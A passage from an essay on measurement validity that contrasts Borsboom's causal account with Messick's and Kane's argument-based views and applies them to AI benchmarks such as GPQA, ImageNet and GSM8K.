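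Borsboom answers the problem of the selected staff by denying that validity is a correlation. If a metre stick is used on rods that all have the same length, the readings cannot correlate with the lengths, because neither varies, but the stick still measures length. The causal claim is that if the rods differed in length, the readings would differ too. Likewise, the fall in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.28 reflects who is in the sample and is not evidence against the test. This argument refutes Guilford's view but not Messick's, because Messick did not equate validity with a correlation either.

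Messick defined validity as a judgement. Borsboom objects that this confuses a fact about measurement with the evidence for it. In his view, whether a test measures reading comprehension is a fact about the test and the children who take it, separate from whether anyone has good reason to believe it does. He therefore uses "validity" for the property being judged and "validation" for the work of finding out whether a test has it.

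Suppose that for ten years every study supports interpreting a test's scores as a measure of reading comprehension, and then a researcher finds that children can answer most of the questions without reading the passages. By Messick's definition, the validity of the interpretation was high and then fell, although neither the test nor the children had changed. On the causal account, people had been wrong about the test all along. Most people would describe the discovery this way, which is an advantage of the causal account.

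Borsboom also argues that "valid" adds nothing to "true" when people apply it to interpretations. The interpretation "IQ tests measure intelligence" is correct if IQ tests measure intelligence. An interpretation can also be sound when the test is worthless. He imagines a test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. Evidence would amply support the interpretation that the answers measure no psychological attribute, so that interpretation would be valid even though the test is not.

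A defender of Messick could concede the example but reply that decisions are neither true nor false. Moving a child to a remedial class may be well or badly justified, and facts about what the test measures do not settle which. Borsboom agrees that such decisions need scrutiny, but thinks this scrutiny does not belong in the definition of validity. The measurement specialist Gregory Cizek has also argued for treating the justification of a use separately. The defender could add that people can learn what a test measures only through evidence, so a school that must place its pupils in June has to rely on the evidence it has by then.

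On this account, validity has no degrees because a causal relation either exists or does not. Reliability and freedom from bias describe how well a test measures an attribute, and that question makes sense only if the test measures the attribute at all. Borsboom doubts that anyone could combine such qualities into one overall degree of validity. If intelligence accounts for more of the variation in scores on one IQ test than on another, but the first test is biased against women, it is unclear which is "more valid".

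In another of his examples, a medical training programme selects people from two ethnic groups. The figures here are invented. Ability averages 100 in both groups, with a variance of 200 in group A and 100 in group B. The test measures ability without bias, but chance errors add a variance of 50 to the scores. The best estimate of a person's ability lies between the group average and the person's score, and it is closer to the score when the group's scores are more reliable. Reliability is 200/250 = 0.80 in group A and 100/150 = 0.67 in group B, so a score of 120 gives an estimated ability of 116 in group A and about 113 in group B. To admit only people with an estimated ability of at least 115, the programme would need cut-offs of about 119 for group A and 122.5 for group B.

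Many applicants would think that unfair. But with one cut-off for everybody, the programme would turn away some people with better prospects than others it admits. It could look for a test on which the same score predicts equally well in both groups, but such a test would generally be a biased measure of ability. Borsboom thinks Messick's matrix implies that good measurement, good prediction and fairness add up to validity, and he concludes that they do not. The example refutes any scheme that adds up scores for each quality. It is a weaker objection to an overall judgement, since a person can weigh all three and report that no available cut-off satisfies them together.

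### Doubtful constructs and mixed causes

The causal account is hardest to apply when nobody is sure that the attribute exists. Borsboom does not see how a test could measure attitudes to nuclear energy if attitudes did not exist, and he criticises Messick for applying the concept of validity even to attributes that are not real. He also thinks Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws fails to identify what a test measures. If a theory describes intelligence only as positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour, many other attributes, such as years of schooling, also fit the description.

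This is a fair objection to anyone who says that a test measures something while declining to say whether the thing exists. But the causal account leaves testers waiting on disputes that may last decades. Until psychologists agree on whether general intelligence exists, a cautious tester can call an IQ test valid only conditionally. In the meantime, Borsboom would let an employer use the scores to predict performance without calling the test a valid measure of anything, which would be enough for many employers.

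He also requires us to believe only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, takes a related view of *g*, the general factor that researchers extract from the correlations among mental tests. Hood argues that psychologists are committed in practice to treating abilities as real, but that *g* makes sense only as a relation between people, not as a cause inside any one of them. This makes the attribute easier to believe in, but if nothing inside John corresponds to *g*, someone still has to explain why his answers differ from Mary's, and the explanation may be different for another pair of people.

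With some constructs, cause and effect run the other way. Researchers calculate socio-economic status from facts such as a person's income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves a person's status, but the status did not cause the pay rise. Borsboom calls such a constructed figure an index, and holds that the choice of ingredients is a matter of convention and usefulness. An AI leaderboard that averages scores on coding, mathematics and general knowledge would also be an index, unless someone showed that a single ability caused the scores on all three. The distinction is useful, but an education ministry that distributes money by an index of status still needs to know whether the index identifies the schools that need help, and for Messick this is a question of validity like any other.

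Most scores also have more than one cause. Differences in mathematical competence and in reading both produce differences in scores on the wordy mathematics test, so on the causal account the test is valid for measuring both. Borsboom accepts this kind of result, and says that an IQ test may be valid for both intelligence and dyslexia. Similarly, the height of grass is a valid measure of seed quality, but once a gardener has mown half the lawn, it is also a valid measure of where the mower has been. To measure one attribute alone, a tester must find people who do not differ in the others, or block the others' effects. A teacher could give the wordy test only to fluent readers, or read the problems aloud.

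Someone worried about construct-irrelevant variance would do the same. But hearing that the test is valid for both attributes does little to help a teacher who wants to know what a particular low score shows.

*Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2020) makes this a general objection by distinguishing a strict and a lenient reading of "variations in the attribute cause variations in the outcomes". On the strict reading, every difference in the attribute must affect the score, and nothing else may. No test meets that condition, because a finite number of questions cannot detect every small difference in ability, and motivation and mood also affect scores. On the lenient reading, only some differences in the attribute need to cause some differences in the scores. But then a survey of holiday trips would be a valid measure of intelligence if intelligence affects income and income affects how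 often people travel for pleasure. An examination would also be a valid measure of air pollution, which has a small effect on the results.

Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the holiday survey is valid but very poor, because they separate whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so. Larroulet Philippi sees little value in identifying instruments that are valid but no good. He also warns of confusion, since most people take "valid" to express approval. A critic who showed that a test was biased would still have to concede that it was valid. The reply is consistent, but it makes validity so easy to achieve that test users need other concepts to settle nearly everything they want to know.

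### A return to the test's content

In 2007 Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, two specialists in educational measurement, made a more practical objection. They argued that the unified theory was too broad to guide the people who build school tests. They proposed starting with what developers can study in the test itself: its content, the mental processes its questions call for, and its reliability. This evidence would establish validity, largely under the old name of content validity. Researchers would treat the test's place in a wider theory, its usefulness for a purpose, and its effects on people as external matters and study them separately.

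This is attractive for an end-of-year algebra test, because the syllabus sets out what pupils should know and the developers control the questions. They can do much of the work before any pupil sits the test, whereas correlational studies may take years.

Several theorists replied in the same journal. Susan Embretson agreed that internal evidence establishes what a test measures, but wanted to keep construct validity as the framework for all the evidence, so that findings from outside the test could feed back into its design. Stephen Sireci objected that serious validation must combine a theory of the construct, judgements about content and data on how people perform. Robert Mislevy welcomed the attention to design and argued that Messick's broader concept could already accommodate it.

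The wordy mathematics test supports these critics. Its questions may match the syllabus and its scores may be reliable even though reading affects them. A study of the processes pupils use to solve the problems would reveal this, and Lissitz and Samuelsen did include such processes. But the developer cannot tell from a list of topics whether the reading is irrelevant.

Part of Lissitz and Samuelsen's proposal can survive without the claim that validity belongs to the test. Salaudeen and colleagues say their view is closest to Lissitz and Samuelsen's, and they keep content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity as separate headings for AI evaluation. They do this because a narrow claim needs less evidence. For example, an evaluator can support the claim that a model accurately answers questions from a certain textbook by sampling the questions and counting the right answers,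 without a theory of mathematical reasoning. But Salaudeen and colleagues apply all five headings to the claim someone makes from the score, rather than to the test.

### Whether both sides can be right

In a 2009 article, Hood argued that the two camps had been answering different questions. Borsboom and colleagues describe what it is for a test to measure something, while Messick describes how people come to know that it does. If so, the views are compatible, and a researcher can believe that a reading test measures comprehension because differences in comprehension cause differences in scores, then use all of Messick's kinds of evidence to find out whether they do.

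Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this view to AI benchmarks. They treat the two accounts as complementary but focus on interpretations, because they want to know what researchers may conclude from a score. One of their cases is ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort images into fixed classes. Under suitable sampling conditions, a program's score supports a conclusion about how often it will misclassify new images from the same source. Concluding that the field is getting better at classifying images in general requires further assumptions. Researchers can examine those assumptions without first deciding whether "image classification" names a single attribute inside a program.

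Hood's division works well for interpretations. Larroulet Philippi makes a similar distinction, which he compares to the one between a true belief and a justified belief, and he concludes that Messick defined validation rather than validity. But Messick's definition also covers actions, and the causal account has no counterpart to the appropriateness of an action. People who accept the division still have to decide whether the use of a score is part of validity.

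Larroulet Philippi also argues that validity depends on the purpose even when it is treated as a fact about the instrument, independent of what anyone knows. His main example is the seventeen-question Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Under certain conditions, researchers could properly use it to judge whether depression is more common in one region than in another. But some of its questions are about sleep. Citing the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, he points out that a drug that only helped people sleep would improve their scores and might pass for an antidepressant. The scale may therefore be good enough for comparing regions but not for testing that drug.

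One might answer that the scale has a fixed degree of validity and that some purposes simply demand more. Larroulet Philippi denies that there is always such a degree, because instruments can be good in different ways. Take two yes-or-no tests for depression, with invented figures. Test A detects everyone who is depressed and correctly clears 60 per cent of those who are not. Test B detects only 60 per cent of depressed people but clears everyone else. One measure of causal strength, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the chance of a positive result in a depressed person minus the chance in a person who is not depressed:

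Test A: 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60

Test B: 0.60 − 0.00 = 0.60

Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. Test A is positive for 460 people, including all 100 who are depressed. Test B is positive for 60, all of them depressed, and misses the other 40. A clinic that wants to rule out depression should use test A, because a negative result is conclusive. A clinic about to start a treatment with serious side effects should use test B, because a positive result is conclusive. The two tests have equal figures for causal strength, which don't show this difference, and any ranking that put one test above the other would be wrong for one of the clinics.

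The argument shows that a test has no single degree of validity that holds for every purpose. It does not refute Borsboom and colleagues, who can say that both tests are valid and that the clinics are comparing the tests' quality. The remaining dispute is whether "valid" should mean that a test meets a minimum condition for measuring an attribute or that it suits the purpose at hand. Even the second meaning is not quite Messick's, since a test could suit a clinic's purpose before anyone had gathered evidence that it did.

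### What a validator may claim

On the causal account, a publisher may state without qualification, "This test is valid for measuring reading comprehension." This is a strong claim, because the publisher is saying that comprehension exists and that differences in it produce differences in the scores. Borsboom thinks that the best support for such a claim is an explanation of how test-takers arrive at their answers, and that a table of correlations cannot replace it. Developers should have that explanation before they write the questions. The publisher would then report reliability, bias and usefulness for placing children separately from validity.

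A publisher who follows the *Standards* has to name the conclusion, the people and the use. For example, the publisher might say that the scores support conclusions about how well eight-year-olds taught in English understand short stories, for the purpose of offering extra help. This is clumsier than calling the test valid, but it is safer because a school might take the word "valid" as permission to make children repeat a year.

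Validity does not automatically carry over to a new population on either view. Although Borsboom treats validity as a property of the test, he accepts that an attribute may influence scores in one population and not in another. Larroulet Philippi gives the example of the mercury thermometer, which works only above the temperature at which mercury freezes. He adds that researchers who have validated a scale in France do not assume that a good translation will be valid in Chile.

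The two views differ in what must be checked again when scores are used for a new decision. The causal account requires only evidence that differences in the attribute still produce differences in the scores, so the firm whose correlation fell to 0.28 would have no reason to doubt its test. On Messick's view, the firm must also ask whether the evidence supports the new decision, and the low correlation counts against using the scores for promotions.

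The process behind an AI model's scores can change from one release to the next. Once contamination has raised one model's score, evidence from earlier models no longer shows what that score means. Differences between models' scores can also disappear. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy. On the causal account, MNIST may be as valid a test of digit recognition as ever, since a worse program would still score lower. But an evaluator choosing between two of the best programs would learn almost nothing from their scores, and on Messick's view should not cite those scores as evidence that one is better.

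## Stating the interpretation and the use before judging them

If validity belongs to interpretations and uses, a tester has to state an interpretation and a use before there is anything to validate. Stating them also gives the tester a way to choose evidence, which is necessary because almost any fact about a test could count as evidence and no one can collect it all. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers got far more help with carrying out each kind of study than with choosing between them. For example, 16 of the 25 standards in the validity chapter of the 1985 *Standards* dealt with correlations with a criterion. A tester who is told only that more evidence is better will probably collect whatever is easiest to get, without knowing whether it helps or how much work is left.

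### What to write down

The scores on a test can be interpreted in more than one way. Kane gives the example of a test with passages and questions about them. A tester could take the scores to show skill at answering questions about passages, reading comprehension more broadly, verbal aptitude, or even intelligence. The tester has to choose, and the choice determines what evidence is needed. Skill at answering such questions is the easiest of the four interpretations to defend and the least interesting. A tester who chooses intelligence has to account for bright children who may score low because they have had little practice in reading.

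A useful statement covers the construct and its limits, the people or model tested, the conditions, and the decision that will follow. Suppose a college uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. It might write:

> The score shows how well a first-year student can do the algebra that our calculus course requires, working alone for an hour without a calculator. It does not show how quickly the student would learn algebra, or how good the student is at mathematics in general. Students who answer at least 24 of the 40 questions correctly enter calculus, and the others take the remedial course first.

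Each phrase in the statement limits what the college has to prove. The statement refers to "our calculus course", so a college with a different course cannot assume that the evidence applies there. It also excludes any claim about how quickly students learn, so an adviser who tells a low scorer to give up engineering is going beyond it.

The Health Literacy Questionnaire, which Gill and colleagues considered for prisons, is a real example of how a claim can be made more exact. Its developers wanted to detect a wide range of health literacy needs and to serve purposes from population surveys to the evaluation of treatments. In *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021) restate the interpretation as a profile of strengths and needs on nine separate scales. They list three uses: describing a population, choosing what a health programme should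 concentrate on, and measuring whether the programme worked. Because the interpretation treats the scales separately, someone who added the nine scores into one figure would need a new argument. The uses also need different evidence, since a scale could describe a city's population well but be too coarse to detect what people gained from a ten-week course.

For an AI model, the statement should identify the model's version, settings and scaffold, since the same model may do much better with tools and more time. It should also specify what the scoring program checks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for benchmarks that test AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Its four fields are the kind of work, the setting, the product the work should leave behind, and the part of that product that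 the score reflects.

A passing score often supports a narrower claim than the task suggests. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check, among other things, whether the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the stored records with the originals. Hua and colleagues altered three scripts that still passed all six tests, and one extra check caught them. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could change the source data and still pass. A pass on the upload task therefore supports the claim that the agent can store a file in the right place, but not that it can transfer records correctly.

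Hua and colleagues count an unchecked requirement as a fault only if the task or the benchmark's own claim includes it. The benchmark's makers should then add a check or narrow the claim. If the requirement belongs only to the wider job, as a manager's final signature on a grant report does, the score can still support the original claim, and the makers need only state that claim's limits.

### Kane's chain of inferences

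In Kane's method, the tester first writes out the inferences that lead from a performance to a conclusion and a decision, and the assumptions behind them. Kane called this the interpretive argument in 1990 and later the interpretation/use argument. The tester then builds a validity argument, using evidence and reasoning to judge whether those inferences hold. Kane developed the method in a 1992 article, a 2006 handbook chapter and a 2013 article. Brennan's *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"* (2013) lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For theoretical constructs such as health literacy, Hawkins and colleagues follow the 2006 chapter in adding a theory-based interpretation, which connects the scores to a theory of the construct. Kane's own example, the placement test, needs only the four inferences in Brennan's list.

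Scoring turns a student's answers into a number. It assumes that the answer key is correct, that markers apply the rules the same way for everyone, and that the rule for combining answers makes sense. Messick pointed out that Kane's 1992 analysis did not examine the combining rule. Suppose the test has ten questions on each of four skills: fractions, exponents, equations and graphs. Ana scores 7, 6, 7 and 6, and Ben scores 10, 10, 0 and 6. Both total 26 and enter calculus, although Ben got every equation question wrong and will have to solve equations every week.

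Messick's alternative is to set a separate minimum for each skill. A minimum of five would admit Ana to calculus but not Ben. But ten questions are a small sample of a skill. A student who has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring below 24 in total, but about an 18 per cent chance of scoring below five on at least one skill. Separate minimums would therefore keep students like Ben out of calculus but also hold back more students who are ready. Neither rule is obviously right, so the college should say which it chose and defend that choice.

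Generalization is the college's inference from this score to the score the student would get on similar occasions. As Kane points out, people report that John got 60 on the placement test without adding that he took it on 6 May in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it. They are assuming that his score would have been much the same on another day, in another room or with another marker. Reliability studies can test this assumption.

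Extrapolation goes further, from the test to the algebra students use in calculus. The test may consist of separate multiple-choice questions, whereas a calculus student has to work out which technique to use partway through a longer problem. Kane recommends examining the calculus course to find out exactly which algebra it uses. The college can then check the test against a list of those skills, instead of relying on the vague assumption that students need "algebra".

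The decision depends on assumptions that people often leave unstated. The cut-off must be in the right place. The remedial course must teach the missing skills and improve students' chances in calculus, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from the course. The college also assumes that a separate course is better than a calculus course with a more flexible pace, and that preventing failures is worth the cost.

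Suppose the college runs a trial with 200 students who scored just below the cut-off. It sends 100 of them, chosen at random, straight into calculus, and 58 pass. The other 100 take the remedial course first, and 60 later pass calculus. For students near the cut-off, the extra course made almost no difference to the pass rate, so placing them in it is hard to defend, even if the test measured their algebra perfectly.

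Some of the inferences depend on others. If the test requires too much reading, the college can no longer trust its conclusions about algebra or about readiness for calculus. But if the test predicts poorly because the calculus lecturer teaches the necessary algebra in class, only the conclusion about readiness fails, and the score may still be a good measure of algebra. Kane made the general point in 2013 that rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation it relies on, and that validating the interpretation does not validate the use.

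Kane advises testers to work on the weakest assumptions. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so another study of that would add little, but the cut-off deserves close attention. He divides the work into two stages. The tester first develops the argument and the test together, changing either one when they do not fit, and then tries to refute the argument with data. Every study has assumptions of its own, so the checking could go on forever. At some point the tester has to take certain things for granted, just as a psychologist measuring reaction times assumes that a working timer measures time.

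Messick's criticism of the placement example exposes a weakness in the method. The person who writes the argument also decides what goes into it, and assumptions that nobody notices are not tested. Kane recognized this danger and thought outside critics could help find hidden assumptions. A written argument at least gives those critics something definite to examine. A tester can also go through Messick's six aspects of validity to see what the argument has left out.

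### From a broad idea to a benchmark

AI evaluations often go wrong before anyone draws an inference from a score, because nobody has said what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. A background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word. A systematized concept is one explicit definition, including how the concept appears in things people can observe. An instrument is the procedure for observing those things, including any instructions, scoring rules and software. The measurements are the results of that procedure.

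Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, an evaluator might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator might then draw on research in linguistics and social psychology to choose certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The evaluator also has to define how the patterns combine, for example by adding up how often each one occurs. The instrument could be a team of trained readers with written guidelines and a program that adds up their counts. If one of a model's answers compares people over 40 to animals once and to objects twice, the measurement for that answer is 3.

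Keeping the levels apart makes faults easier to locate. If the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition is at fault, and better training for the readers will not help. The instrument is at fault if the program leaves one of the counts out of the total, even though the definition may be fine. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes such faults as slippage between the levels. A written definition also lets more people take part. A disabled person might object that the list leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", but could hardly do so if the definition existed only in software.

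Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go directly from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding. They might have disagreed about whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so nobody can say exactly what the scores measure.

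Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning have a similar problem. MATH starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from what AI could contribute to mathematical research. Evaluators may score the final answer, the correctness of each step, or whether any steps are unnecessary. All of these are reasonable to measure, but a model could do well on one and badly on another.

Even a concept that seems technical needs a definition. People worry that models reproduce passages from their training data, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. To measure this, an evaluator must decide how long a passage has to be to count. Suppose a model often repeats runs of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) but never longer ones. It reproduces its training data often if the minimum is 30 tokens, and never if the minimum is 50. In a copyright dispute, a company and a publisher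 could each choose the minimum that favored its side.

Another common mistake is to choose the tasks first and then define what the test measures to fit them. A developer might collect school word problems because a program can mark them easily, and call the result a test of mathematical reasoning. When a critic objects that the test contains no proofs, the developer replies that by mathematical reasoning they meant solving word problems. No evidence could then count against the claim that the test measures mathematical reasoning. Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure has the same problem.

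Changing a definition is acceptable in itself. Kane expected interpretations to change as evidence came in, and Wallach and colleagues accept that cost may force an evaluator to simplify a definition. But the developer should then change the name too. "Accuracy on school word problems" would be a fair description of the score, and anyone could check it on new problems.

### Three claims from one GPQA score

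Most people who cite a benchmark did not build it, so they have to ask what an existing score can support. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest first asking whether the claim concerns a criterion, which one can measure directly, or a construct. They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts who wrote the questions meant them to be "Google-proof", so that a non-expert could not answer them by searching the web. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

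The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three subjects. This is a criterion, and GPQA measures it almost directly. The main check is coverage, since the experts may have favoured some branches of their subjects over others. Experts do much better than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialist knowledge. Anyone extending the claim to other examinations should also test the model on questions from other sources. With those checks, the score is good evidence for the claim.

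A broader claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields. This drops both the multiple-choice format and the limit to three subjects. A simple calculation shows why the format matters. Suppose each question has four options, and the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If it scores 80 per cent, then

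k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.80

so k is about 0.73. Without the options, the model would answer about 73 per cent correctly, or fewer if it had reached some answers by eliminating bad options. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the experts' own accuracy provides a useful standard of comparison, but that nobody had shown that GPQA scores predict results on real graduate examinations. Until someone does, the score gives this claim only moderate support. An evaluator could test it without any theory of scientific reasoning, by removing the options and adding questions from other sciences.

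The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, which carries over to problems outside existing human specialisms. That ability is a construct, and the score alone is weak evidence for it. A model might answer the questions by reasoning, recalling facts, or both. GPQA tried to rule out mere knowledge by giving non-experts access to the web. But they also had limited time, so some may have failed because they were too slow. An evaluator would need to show that GPQA scores agree with scores on other tests of reasoning, and agree less with scores on tests of memory.

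Claims about a benchmark tend to become broader between the paper that introduces it and a company's announcement. The paper may describe a set of science questions, and the company may then present a score on them as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning", as Anthropic did with GPQA in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Anthropic tested answers to multiple-choice questions and claimed that the score measured reasoning. The score may be accurate, so a reader who checks only the score will not notice that the claim has become broader.

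### ImageNet and progress in image classification

Researchers have examined a broad claim based on the ImageNet Challenge one inference at a time. In the challenge, a program received a photograph and made five guesses from a list of 1,000 classes. The answer counted as correct if the photograph's official label was among the five. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. The largest drop came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Researchers widely took the falling error as a sign of progress in image classification generally.

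To assess this claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka use a version of Kane's method. They define the inference, list conditions that would make it valid, look for evidence on each condition, and then reduce the claim to what the evidence supports. They distinguish five inferences that people draw from benchmark scores:

| Inference | What the conclusion is about | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | New data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model; they are a random sample from one source; there are enough of them |
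| Extrapolation | Other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related tasks and data; they are informative about results under other scoring rules |
| Conceptualization | The task in general | The benchmark captures the task; the data represent its classes; the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | The best that any model could do | The models are varied and the dataset is large; it includes the relevant facts |
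| Decision | Whether to act on the score | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker version may be enough for a modest claim. Predictability matters when every model does badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. For the outcomes reported, the best models scored between 0.03 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Before concluding that lives are unpredictable, one would have to rule out that the survey was too small or had missed something important. The ImageNet claim needs only the first three inferences in the table.

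For generalization, the score is an average over the n test images:

error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and f(xᵢ) is the program's set of five guesses. The penalty ℓ is 0 if the label is among the guesses and 1 if it is not. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average they would get from an endless supply of similar images. With about 100 test images for each of 1,000 classes, chance matters very little. The standard error of a rate of 3.57 per cent is

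√(0.0357 × 0.9643 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06 of a percentage point. For a single class with 100 images it would be nearly 2 points, so the total is much more trustworthy than the figure for, say, teapots.

The independence of the test images is more doubtful. Researchers used the same images for years and built on whatever designs had done well on them, so the images indirectly influenced later programs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered a new set of images by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new images, but the programs ranked in the same order. The gap was smaller for newer programs, which should not have happened if the programs had merely adapted to the old images. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets were assembled. This explanation implies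 that the programs had not simply fitted the test images, but also that their error rates did not carry over even to a close copy of ImageNet.

Nobody can directly test whether ImageNet's images are a random sample from one source. The images came from web search engines. At least ten crowdworkers labeled each one, and images on which they disagreed were discarded. The results therefore apply best to photographs that people find easy to name.

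The evidence on extrapolation is similarly mixed. When Simon Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet programs on other classification tasks, the programs ranked in almost the same order. On two newer datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot, accuracy fell a lot, but rankings stayed stable. Six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet gave similar improvements when researchers trained programs on ImageNot instead. But small corruptions of the images could sharply reduce accuracy. Rankings also stay much the same under other scoring rules, although the differences between programs shrink when experts allow several correct labels for an image.

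Conceptualization depends more on argument than on data. ImageNet's makers drew most of the 1,000 classes at random from a larger collection and looked for variety in size, pose and lighting, so the dataset is a reasonable sample of what people mean by classifying images. But the collection follows an English word database, and they added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder.

The labels are a more serious problem. Each image has only one label, although about 20 per cent have several plausible ones. Suppose each of those images had two plausible labels, and a flawless program chose between them at random. With one guess per image, it would be marked wrong on about 10 per cent of all images. Allowing five guesses largely removes this penalty but produces other odd results. Given a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel"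 and "fan" gets full credit, while a program given a picture of the same dog in a street gets none if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports a claim about rankings much better than one about absolute error. Programs that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks, so the falling error shows progress. But it doesn't show that the best programs of 2015 misclassified 3.57 per cent of images in general, or that they made an eighth as many mistakes as those of 2010. The ranking is enough for a researcher deciding which design to build on, but a factory that wants to know how many faulty parts a camera will miss has to test the program on its own parts.

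## Checking the tasks and how they are solved

Once the college has listed the algebra its calculus course requires, it can check whether the forty questions cover that algebra. Messick calls this the content aspect of validity. The college also needs evidence about how students solve the questions, which is the substantive aspect, because even a test that covers its subject well may let people score highly using methods the tester didn't intend.

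### Covering the domain

A tester first has to decide what the domain includes. Messick recommends job analysis (studying what workers do) for an employment test and curriculum analysis for a school test. He also wants a theory of what makes the tasks difficult. If algebra is hard because students must keep several steps in mind, a developer can write a harder question by adding a step. Adding obscure words would only create difficulty that is irrelevant to algebra.

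The tasks then have to represent the domain. Messick wanted testers to sample them by importance, which can differ from how often they occur. Suppose a city needs a test for people who answer emergency calls, and an analyst logs 1,000 calls. In 900 of them, the handler takes an address and sends a crew. In 80, callers do not know where they are, and in 20 the handler has to talk someone through resuscitation. A 50-question test that copied these proportions would have one question on resuscitation. If experts judge that mistakes on the three kinds of call do harm in the ratio 1 to 5 to 25, the analyst can multiply each count by its harm value to get weights of 900, 400 and 500. The test would then have 25 questions on routine calls, 11 on finding the caller and 14 on resuscitation.

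Messick also suggested looking at what distinguishes experts, which may lead to a different test. If nearly every trained handler takes addresses well, questions about addresses won't help the city choose whom to promote, although they belong in a test for new recruits.

Finally, experts judge whether each question is relevant to the job and whether the whole set represents it. Fifty good questions on resuscitation would all be relevant, but they would leave out the rest of the job.

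AI benchmarks often fall short here because their makers use whatever questions already exist. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

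Bean and colleagues studied how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and found 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

They found that 21.8 per cent of the papers did not define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Of those that did, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, as often happens with ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Of all the papers, 46.6 per cent gave no evidence of validity, and 84.0 per cent compared models without a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty.

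The figure for evidence may be too high, since it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, an error of several percentage points would not change the overall pattern.

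Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define what the benchmark measures, state what the definition excludes, and measure any separate parts separately.
- Measure only that, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
- Choose tasks that represent the full range of possible tasks.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
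- Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some questions secret.
- Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty of each main score.
- Analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct.
- Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining how the tasks and the scoring rule relate to the definition.

They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask its makers to explain any they skip.

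Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems much like the wordy mathematics test. Its makers said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they did not separate the two. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics problems, but less clearly valid for measuring logical reasoning.

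### Whether the intended skill produces the answer

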